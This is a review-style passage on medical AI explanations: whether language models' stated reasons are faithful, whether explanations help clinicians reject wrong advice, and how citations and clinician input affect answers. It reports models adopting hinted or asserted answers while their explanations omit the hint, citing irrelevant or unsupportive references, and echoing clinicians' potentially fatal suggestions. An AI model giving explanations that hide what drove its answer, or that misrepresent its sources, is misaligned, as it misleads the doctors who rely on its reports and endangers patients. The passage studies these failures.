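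| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B, distilled) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion was more effective than the false evidence, but responses mentioned it less often. Among responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% to 88% still gave the suggested answer, whereas the model usually hadn't followed the false evidence when its response didn't mention it. If an explanation doesn't mention a cue, the reader therefore can't tell whether the model followed it.

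Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of hint types in *MedOmni-45°*, with 1,804 questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the test, did so between 20% and 30% of the time. Acknowledgement also depended heavily on the kind of hint. Hints that appealed to a model's own earlier answer rarely changed the result, but models acknowledged them less than 10% of the time on average.

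Ji and colleagues' published formula doesn't match how they discuss these numbers. It counts the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer and also mentioned the hint, as a share of all hinted questions. Suppose a model switches on 200 of 1,000 hinted questions and mentions the hint in 150 of those. The formula gives 15%, although the model mentioned the hint in 75% of its switches. A model that never switched would score zero. The 84% is presumably a share of switched answers, since Ji and colleagues also report that QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average.

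### Same answer, different reasons

A hospital might try to compensate for the weakness of one model's explanation by asking several models and trusting the answers they share. Bolla and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of their six models. On average, a pair gave the same answer to 81.2% of questions, but the overlap between the concepts they cited was only 0.088. The overlap is the number of concepts the two lists share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 1/9, or 0.11. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 0.093.

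Bolla and colleagues correctly conclude that agreement on an answer doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it, but the overlap figure exaggerates the disagreement. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.13, so lists from two different models differed about as much as lists from the same model. Naming probably explains much of this. "Cardiac anomalies" and "single overriding vessel" describe the same finding in the newborn, but a comparison by name would count them as different. Even two models that each picked five facts at random from the same 12, and named them identically, would average an overlap of about 0.28.

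Two language models giving different reasons for the same answer isn't necessarily a bad sign. As with a colleague's second opinion, their agreement is worth more if they relied on different evidence. But models that learned from much of the same text may share a mistake and justify it in different words. Comparing their reasons won't reveal that, so someone has to count how often both are wrong on the same case.

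### From exam questions to patients

Exam questions differ from clinical work in ways that affect these scores. A question writer picks a dozen or so facts and guarantees that one option is best. A real record may repeat a diagnosis in 20 notes, so removing one mention would affect the answer even less than in an exam. Real recommendations are also free text, and a small change in a drug dose could matter more than a change from option A to option B.

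Models may have seen these public questions during training. When Xu and colleagues reordered the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%, which suggests that it relied partly on the answer's position. If a model has only memorized that the answer to a question about mountain sickness is A, its choice isn't based on clinical reasons, so any explanation it writes is likely to be unfaithful. This problem might not arise with a new patient. The newer models in Afolabi and colleagues' study stayed at least 80% accurate when the researchers moved the right answer to another position.

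The models are also small or old by current standards. The 72.9% comes from models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the correlations of 0.30 to 0.50 come from models released in 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.4, the most recent model in any of these studies, dates from March 2026. It resisted misleading text much better than the small DeepSeek model did, but its responses mentioned that text less often. Greater ability doesn't seem to make a model's responses more likely to mention misleading text, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

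The hint experiments are the strongest evidence on this question. They show that widely used models can take an answer from a line of text and then give a clinical argument that never mentions that line. This happens often when the line simply states the answer. A doctor therefore can't assume that an explanation lists everything that influenced the model's answer.

The removal experiments are much weaker evidence on whether the reasons a model does give influenced its answer. A fact can influence an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, so the 10% and 23.3% are not the shares of stated reasons that are true. A better test would ask each question many times, use rewordings as a control, and remove the cited facts both one at a time and together. It would also use real records, since none of these studies has measured how often a model's reasons are faithful when it advises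 on an actual patient.

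## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped doctors notice wrong advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, a randomised experiment tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

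Without AI, the participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, people who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped slightly or not at all. Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy people lost with the biased model.

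### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) points out that this requires avoiding both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is overriding right advice. A single accuracy figure may not show that one mistake has become less common while the other has become more common.

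*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, along with explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time.

| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
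| Appropriate reliance, all cases | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People became more willing to agree with the advice. The share of right advice they followed rose by 9.6 points, and the share of wrong advice rose by 8.4 points. Right advice was three times as common, so the total in the bottom row went up even though people's judgement hadn't improved.

The same arithmetic applies to any explanation that makes people agree more. If it adds g points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs l points when the AI is wrong, it raises overall accuracy only when the AI's own accuracy, a, is high enough:

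a × g > (1 − a) × l, or a > l / (g + l)

Here the threshold is 8.4 / (9.6 + 8.4), or about 47%, so with an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made decisions slightly worse. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI and that all mistakes are equally serious. In medicine they rarely are, since missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole.

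*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much clinicians rely on AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Explanations should help most when their quality matches the quality of the advice. Kayser and colleagues tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 films. The AI suggested one finding per film, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Twenty films came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI models, but the same network made all the predictions.

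The researchers split the radiologists' ratings of medical correctness at the midpoint and named the four resulting combinations. The table includes the aspiration and bleeding cases described earlier.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: the AI suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped people see the mistake | Misleading: the AI suggested bleeding into the lung, and people tended to agree |
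| Right advice | Confusing: the AI identified aspiration, but people did worse than with no explanation | Convincing: the AI identified pneumonia, and most people accepted it |

Across all the films, the four formats made no significant difference to accuracy, but differences appeared when right and wrong advice were analysed separately. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both text and heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a higher-rated text than when it came with no explanation.

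People were generally more likely to accept the AI's suggestion with a written explanation (67.3% of the time) than with the other formats (63.8% on average). This helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because people who saw only the text were less likely than the others to reject the advice.

Text and a heat map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, with better explanations for right advice and worse ones for wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When they didn't match, people given both text and a map did 3.9 points worse than people given neither, a difference just short of statistical significance. The combination may help because the doctor can check the text against the map. If the text describes fluid at the base of the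 left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, one of them must be wrong or incomplete, and the doctor has a reason to look at the film again.

These results don't show that heat maps protect people from wrong advice. For wrong advice as a whole, the significant differences were between text and the formats with a map, so the maps may only have been less harmful than text. This explanation would fit the experiment with the biased model, where heat maps made little difference.

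### Does step-by-step reasoning expose mistakes?

The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, but participants typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

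One group worked without GPT-4. Each of the other three saw its output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
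|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column give separate figures for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning has only one figure because it never produced a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation.

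Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but this holds only in comparison with the list of five, which led many radiologists to accept a wrong first choice. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. That comparison is based on only four wrong diagnoses in the reasoning group and five in the diagnosis-only group, not necessarily for the same patients.

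Part of the reasoning group's 7.2-point advantage over the diagnosis-only group probably came from the model being right more often. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 15 when it didn't. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 can raise the accuracy of doctors who follow the model by up to five points.

The researchers checked for this in two ways and got conflicting results. The reasoning group still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases where the outputs in all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. Those percentages suggest that only eight cases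 qualified, which is too few to rule out a real advantage. The matching also removed the cases where the format had changed the model's answer.

When the model gave step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists accepted 90.8% of right diagnoses if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. If they had been judging the diagnoses by the explanations, the incorrect explanations should have made them more doubtful. They could often tell wrong diagnoses from right ones, probably from what they saw on the scans.

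### Lay people

People who can't judge the medical evidence themselves are less able to challenge a good argument. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Xu team that altered exam questions) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. It gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images or a paragraph written by a language model.

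The table shows the change in people's accuracy once they had AI help, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so written explanations gave the public the largest overall gain, 7.7 points.

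The AI predicted melanoma for one harmless but irregular mole, and the explanation described the mole's two halves as mismatched. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look unusual. The explanations seldom invented features but more often described ambiguous ones as if they were clear, which someone without training would find hard to challenge.

### Medical students

Explanations seem to affect medical students and the public in a similar way, even though the students know more. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 fourth- to sixth-year students in Wuhan 15 prescribing problems, each with five possible drugs. The paper often calls the students physicians. For each problem, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o with or without its reasons, and then divided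 the points again. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.

When the AI's advice was right, students who saw no explanation put an average of 87.4% on the correct drug, and students who saw one put 93.7%. When the advice was wrong, the averages were 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one. Explanations raised the average by 6.3 points in the first case and lowered it by 4.9 in the second, for an overall gain of 3.3 points.

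The harm was greatest among students who had started with the right answer. After wrong advice, they put 21.3% on the correct drug when the advice came with reasons and 35.7% when it didn't. Students who had started with a wrong answer benefited most when GPT-4o was right, putting 88.4% on the correct drug with reasons and 74.6% without.

Khanna and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to work out how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. If a student gives a drug a probability p, and the AI then recommends that drug, the new probability should be:

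p × μ / [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) / 4]

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, and 4 is the number of other drugs. A student who starts at 30% and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should move to about 82%. A student who moves to 93% is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time.

When the AI gave reasons, students on average behaved as if it were 88% accurate in the cases it got right and 79% accurate in the cases it got wrong. Without reasons, the figures were 84% and 76%. Students gave the AI too much weight in both conditions, so the explanations did not cause most of their over-reliance when it was right. The formula assumes that the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across the other four drugs, which is unlikely in real prescribing because some drugs are much easier to confuse than others.

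*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations.

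### Practising doctors

Experienced doctors seem harder to mislead, but the evidence is less clear than the headlines suggest. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task than the public had. The physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph alone and could list three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 when a written explanation came with it.

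Nature Medicine published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Summaries of it differ. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures as the preprint but adds that the difference was not statistically significant.

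Both summaries fit the numbers, but the second is the better interpretation. In the preprint, the estimated difference in accuracy was 8.1 points in favour of the prediction alone, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points in its favour to 4.4 against (p = 0.268). The physicians in this sample did best without an explanation. That result could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the explanatory text improved their accuracy.

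It is also unclear whether the physicians resisted wrong advice. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that they relied on their own training. But the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway, switching to the AI's wrong answer leaves the score unchanged.

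A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were deferential. This measure has a similar weakness, because a physician who rejected the AI's wrong answer but made a different mistake would also count as deferential. Still, both groups faced the same difficult photographs, so experience probably explains at least part of the difference.

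Explanations may help specialists working in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists with a system that explains its predictions in terms dermatologists use. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant but small. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Such a gain could come from following more right advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both.

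A doctor's expertise also varies from case to case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment for complex sepsis patients in only 47.1% of decisions. Even a senior doctor who doesn't know the best treatment will find it harder to recognize a bad recommendation when the explanation is persuasive.

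### Do wrong answers come with worse explanations?

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice only if explanations of wrong advice are noticeably worse than explanations of correct advice, as the earlier calculation with convincing rationales showed. The experiments have had mixed results on whether they are.

Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model's explanations are equally good, on average, for right and wrong advice, because an explanation depends on what the model has concluded and not on whether the conclusion is true. If so, readers who treat a good explanation as a sign of accuracy will follow both kinds of advice more often. The students' behaviour fits this account, but it doesn't prove that the explanations were equally good.

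Kayser and colleagues' radiologists rated the quality of explanations much lower when the advice was wrong. A poor explanation was therefore a clue that the advice was wrong, and readers seem to have used this clue when they had both text and map. But the text came from a fairly small network trained on hospital reports, and it may have made cruder mistakes than GPT-4o would. If newer models write better arguments for their wrong answers, the clue will become weaker.

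Even when an incorrect explanation is a reliable sign of a wrong diagnosis, it helps only if readers notice the error. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, every wrong diagnosis reached by step-by-step reasoning came with an incorrect explanation, yet radiologists accepted 30.4% of those diagnoses. The members of the public who judged moles trusted written explanations more than heat maps when the AI was right, and the difference was clearest when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

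In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanation quality by planting faulty explanations. Their AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that most influenced each recommendation. In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the list, so that a factor might appear with an influence that made no medical sense. Eight clinicians saw these lists without knowing they were faulty.

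When the explanations were nonsensical, the benefit clinicians had gained from sound ones shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for those with only one to three years' experience. The recommended doses hadn't changed, so the explanations must have altered how the clinicians responded to them. Kayser and colleagues call this a confusing explanation, and it can make people reject good advice. The test was very small, though, and its score combined the accuracy of the clinicians' doses with their confidence. Some of the drop may have been a loss of confidence, which is a reasonable response to a nonsensical list.

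Even the sound explanations in this study may not reflect how the model chose the dose. Three experts reviewed the lists of factors over several rounds, and engineers added constraints until the lists agreed with medical common sense. For example, one constraint discourages the software from reporting that a fall in blood glucose pushed the dose up. The overlap between the experts' chosen factors and the software's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed the explanations, not the dosing model. If that model did raise the dose when glucose fell, the constraint would tend to hide a dangerous fault from the clinician. The lists became more plausible, but the experts' approval doesn't show whether they became more faithful to the model.

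Kayser, Spitzer and Xu all measured whether the explanations were medically correct, but not whether they were faithful. In the skin study, the explanations could have been faithful only by chance, because a language model wrote them about another network's prediction. The experiments therefore show how people respond to true and false medical arguments, but they can't show whether faithful explanations would help people reject more wrong advice.

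### Format and timing

A list of five diagnoses produced the most over-reliance among the radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants often accepted the first item when it was wrong instead of choosing another from the list. The first item was also wrong more often than the single diagnosis in the other formats, so participants had more chances to be misled.

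Showing the AI's uncertainty had mixed effects. Half of the students in Wuhan saw a single recommended drug, and the other half saw two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, students lost 3.1 points when reasons were added to the single recommendation and 6.6 points when reasons were added to the percentages. Khanna and colleagues infer that reasons make uncertain advice seem more certain than it is, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two losses differ. Among students who saw reasons, those who saw percentages put more on the correct drug (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3%), so the percentages may have offered some protection.

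Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before they saw the AI's output and others decide afterwards. Seeing the AI first usually increased the share of deferential participants. Among physicians, the increase was largest for written explanations, at 19 percentage points. After a second look at each case, when both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy did not differ significantly. The order may therefore affect how people reach their answers more than how often they are right, at least with an AI that is usually right.

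Spitzer and colleagues cite research that favours the opposite order, finding that doctors benefit more from a suggestion when they receive it before forming their own hypotheses. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. With a tool like AI Consult, the clinician has at least committed to a diagnosis by entering it before the advice appears.

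How easily the reader can check an explanation may matter more than its format. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly. A radiologist can look at a film and check within seconds for a patch that the explanation names. But a primary care doctor who reads that a rash has a typical pattern for a rare lymphoma may have no quick way to check, so accepting the diagnosis is easier.

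### Trust can rise without better decisions

Trust is a person's belief that the system is dependable. An explanation can raise trust in every recommendation, including the wrong ones, so higher trust doesn't mean people rely on the system more appropriately.

In Ríos-Díaz's survey of Spanish health professionals, explainability influenced trust far more than stated accuracy did. The scenarios had no right answers, so the survey can't show whether the extra trust would have led to better decisions. Still, it shows that a hospital can't use its staff's trust in a tool as evidence that the tool is accurate.

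The participants who read chest X-rays for Kayser and colleagues liked the model with written explanations best and the one with heat maps least. They estimated that the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. They also rated text as the most useful format for deciding whether the AI was right, even though text on its own made them most vulnerable to wrong advice.

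Confidence can also grow faster than accuracy. Clinicians choosing insulin doses rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 without AI, 7.8 when they saw the AI's dose, and 8.5 when they saw both the dose and an explanation. Their average error, compared with an expert panel's dose, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the dose alone. The clinicians also saw the same 40 patients at each stage, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists also became more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when it provided explanations.

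Greater confidence is useful only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Explanations made the students in Wuhan more confident in their answers even when the AI had misled them. After misleading explanations, the novice students in Teng and colleagues' trial were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The primary care physicians did better on this measure. With written explanations, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI's prediction was wrong. Xu and colleagues think the physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about each case. If other studies confirm this, written explanations could help experienced doctors decide when to ask for a second opinion or order another test, even if the explanations don't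 improve the first diagnosis.

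## What can check an explanation from outside the model that wrote it?

Readers often can't tell whether a well-argued recommendation is right. To check the explanation, they need evidence that the model didn't write. A guideline can help show whether the medical claims are true. Deleting a fact from the input and running the model again can help show what caused the answer.

| Check | What it tests | Where the evidence comes from |
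|---|---|---|
| Reading the cited sources | The medical claims | Guidelines and papers, usually ones the system picked |
| Asking again, or asking another model | The medical claims, weakly | The same model, or one that learned from similar text |
| Changing a fact and running the model again | What drove the answer | The model's behaviour |
| Tracing the computation | What drove the answer | Numbers inside the model |
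| Looking at results for similar patients | How likely the answer is to be right | Past patients' outcomes |

### Do the cited sources support the claims?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Tools that search the literature before answering now do well on the first question. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) confirmed no fabrications among 4,979 OpenEvidence references, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

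A reference can lead to a real paper that is irrelevant to the claim. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an identification number from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for every clinical claim. Of the 577 different numbers it produced, 15.3% led to clinically relevant papers and 78.9% led to papers in unrelated fields. A doctor who looked one up would find a genuine paper and might not notice that it was about another disease.

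*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the sources a model cites support its claims. The program it describes, SourceCheckup, splits a model's response into statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model compare every statement with every page. A statement passes if at least one page supports it. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the program's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

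The final version covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The unsupported statements seem to cluster in the same responses. In a sample that a doctor checked for the preprint, responses averaged between four and five statements. If 30% of statements were unsupported at random, only about 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were. One unsupported statement is therefore a reason to check the rest of that response more carefully.

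Asking a model for quotations makes its claims quicker to check, because the reader doesn't have to search a long document. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions answerable from four heart and diabetes guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, had 78.3% fully supported. In one case, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman from 12 weeks, but the quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not when to start.

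Most of these gaps came from incomplete quoting. When the researchers had another model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine without judging the medicine, so that part of the check is unusually independent. Deciding whether the quotation supports the whole claim still takes a careful reader. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can be wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

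Checking that cited sources support a statement does not necessarily show that the statement is accurate. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran 3,611 health questions through Google and examined the AI-written summaries above the search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate when a language model graded them against doctors' criteria. A summary can be accurate even if its citations don't support it, or inaccurate because it faithfully repeats a poor page. The cited pages scored lower than Google's ordinary top results on four of six measures of credibility.

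### What doctors did with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how citations affect doctors' decisions. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the ten most relevant passages to a language model (Llama-4 Scout), and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. It gives no written argument. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

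1. They answered alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and marked whether each passage supported that answer.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Three doctors rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority view. The published percentages imply these counts:

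| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No citation seemed to support it | 25 | 13 |

CORA answered 168 of the 192 questions correctly, or 88%, so a doctor who copied its answers would probably have scored higher than the doctors did. CORA was right 93% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 66% of the time when none did. Reading the citations therefore gave doctors information about whether an answer was right, and more information when none supported it. But 11 of the 24 wrong answers had a citation that most of the raters found supportive.

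Doctors responded strongly to apparent support, whether CORA was right or wrong. The next table covers the decisions in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

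The worrying result is in the bottom row. Doctors who had the right answer usually kept it when CORA's citations looked irrelevant, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake.

That row rests on only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The cause is less clear, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and each doctor rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change the answer. The questions with misleading citations may also have been harder.

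The study also can't show how much the citations contributed to the rise of nearly 12 points, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations and no group simply took a second look at the questions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

They also write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, which seems too strong. A guideline may be out of date, or may generally recommend a drug that is wrong for this patient. A doctor could then read the passage correctly and still be misled.

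Conditions in the study were better than in most clinics. The doctors had to rate every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers also used fewer than half of the original questions, keeping only those for which CORA's search had found enough material. People who use Google's summaries, by contrast, rarely check them against the sources, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite.

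A citation also doesn't show what caused the answer. Across the larger set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-4 was only 1.4 points more accurate with the passages than without them. It could probably have answered most of them from its training, in which case the passages supported the answers without causing them.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking a model's output by rereading it, relying on their gut feeling, looking at its references and challenging it with more questions. Asking the same question in a new conversation is also easy and can expose an unstable answer. A stable answer is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a wrong maximum dose will probably repeat it every time.

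A different model might catch that mistake, unless it learned the same thing. In the earlier example, a model and a colleague were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, so when they agreed, they were right 94% of the time. Now suppose both advisers are models, and similar training text leads them to make the same mistake in 12% of cases. They are then both right in 72% of cases and agree in 84%, so when they agree, they are right 86% of the time (72/84). The second model's agreement therefore raises the doctor's confidence by six points instead of 14. The second model also has no access to what drove the first one's answer, so it can check only the medical argument. Bolla and colleagues found that models often agree on an answer while citing different reasons.

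The doctor's opinion can also influence the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight models. They gave each configuration each case 20 times, first without a clinician's opinion and then with one, and instructed it to do its own analysis.

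| Share of runs in which the model gave at least three of the clinician's items | Before seeing the clinician's list | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |

Some of this agreement is desirable, because the clinician's expert lists included the right diagnosis. The models named the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given these lists. But a doctor who gets the same three diagnoses back can't tell whether the model would have produced them without the list.

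When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models named that diagnosis less often than they had without any input, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The misleading input also included harmful next steps, and independent clinicians judged that some of these could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

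Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs, which cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter helped less with GPT-4o, whose share fell from 77.8% to 29.6%, because GPT-4o repeated many of its potentially fatal steps in most of its runs. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested.

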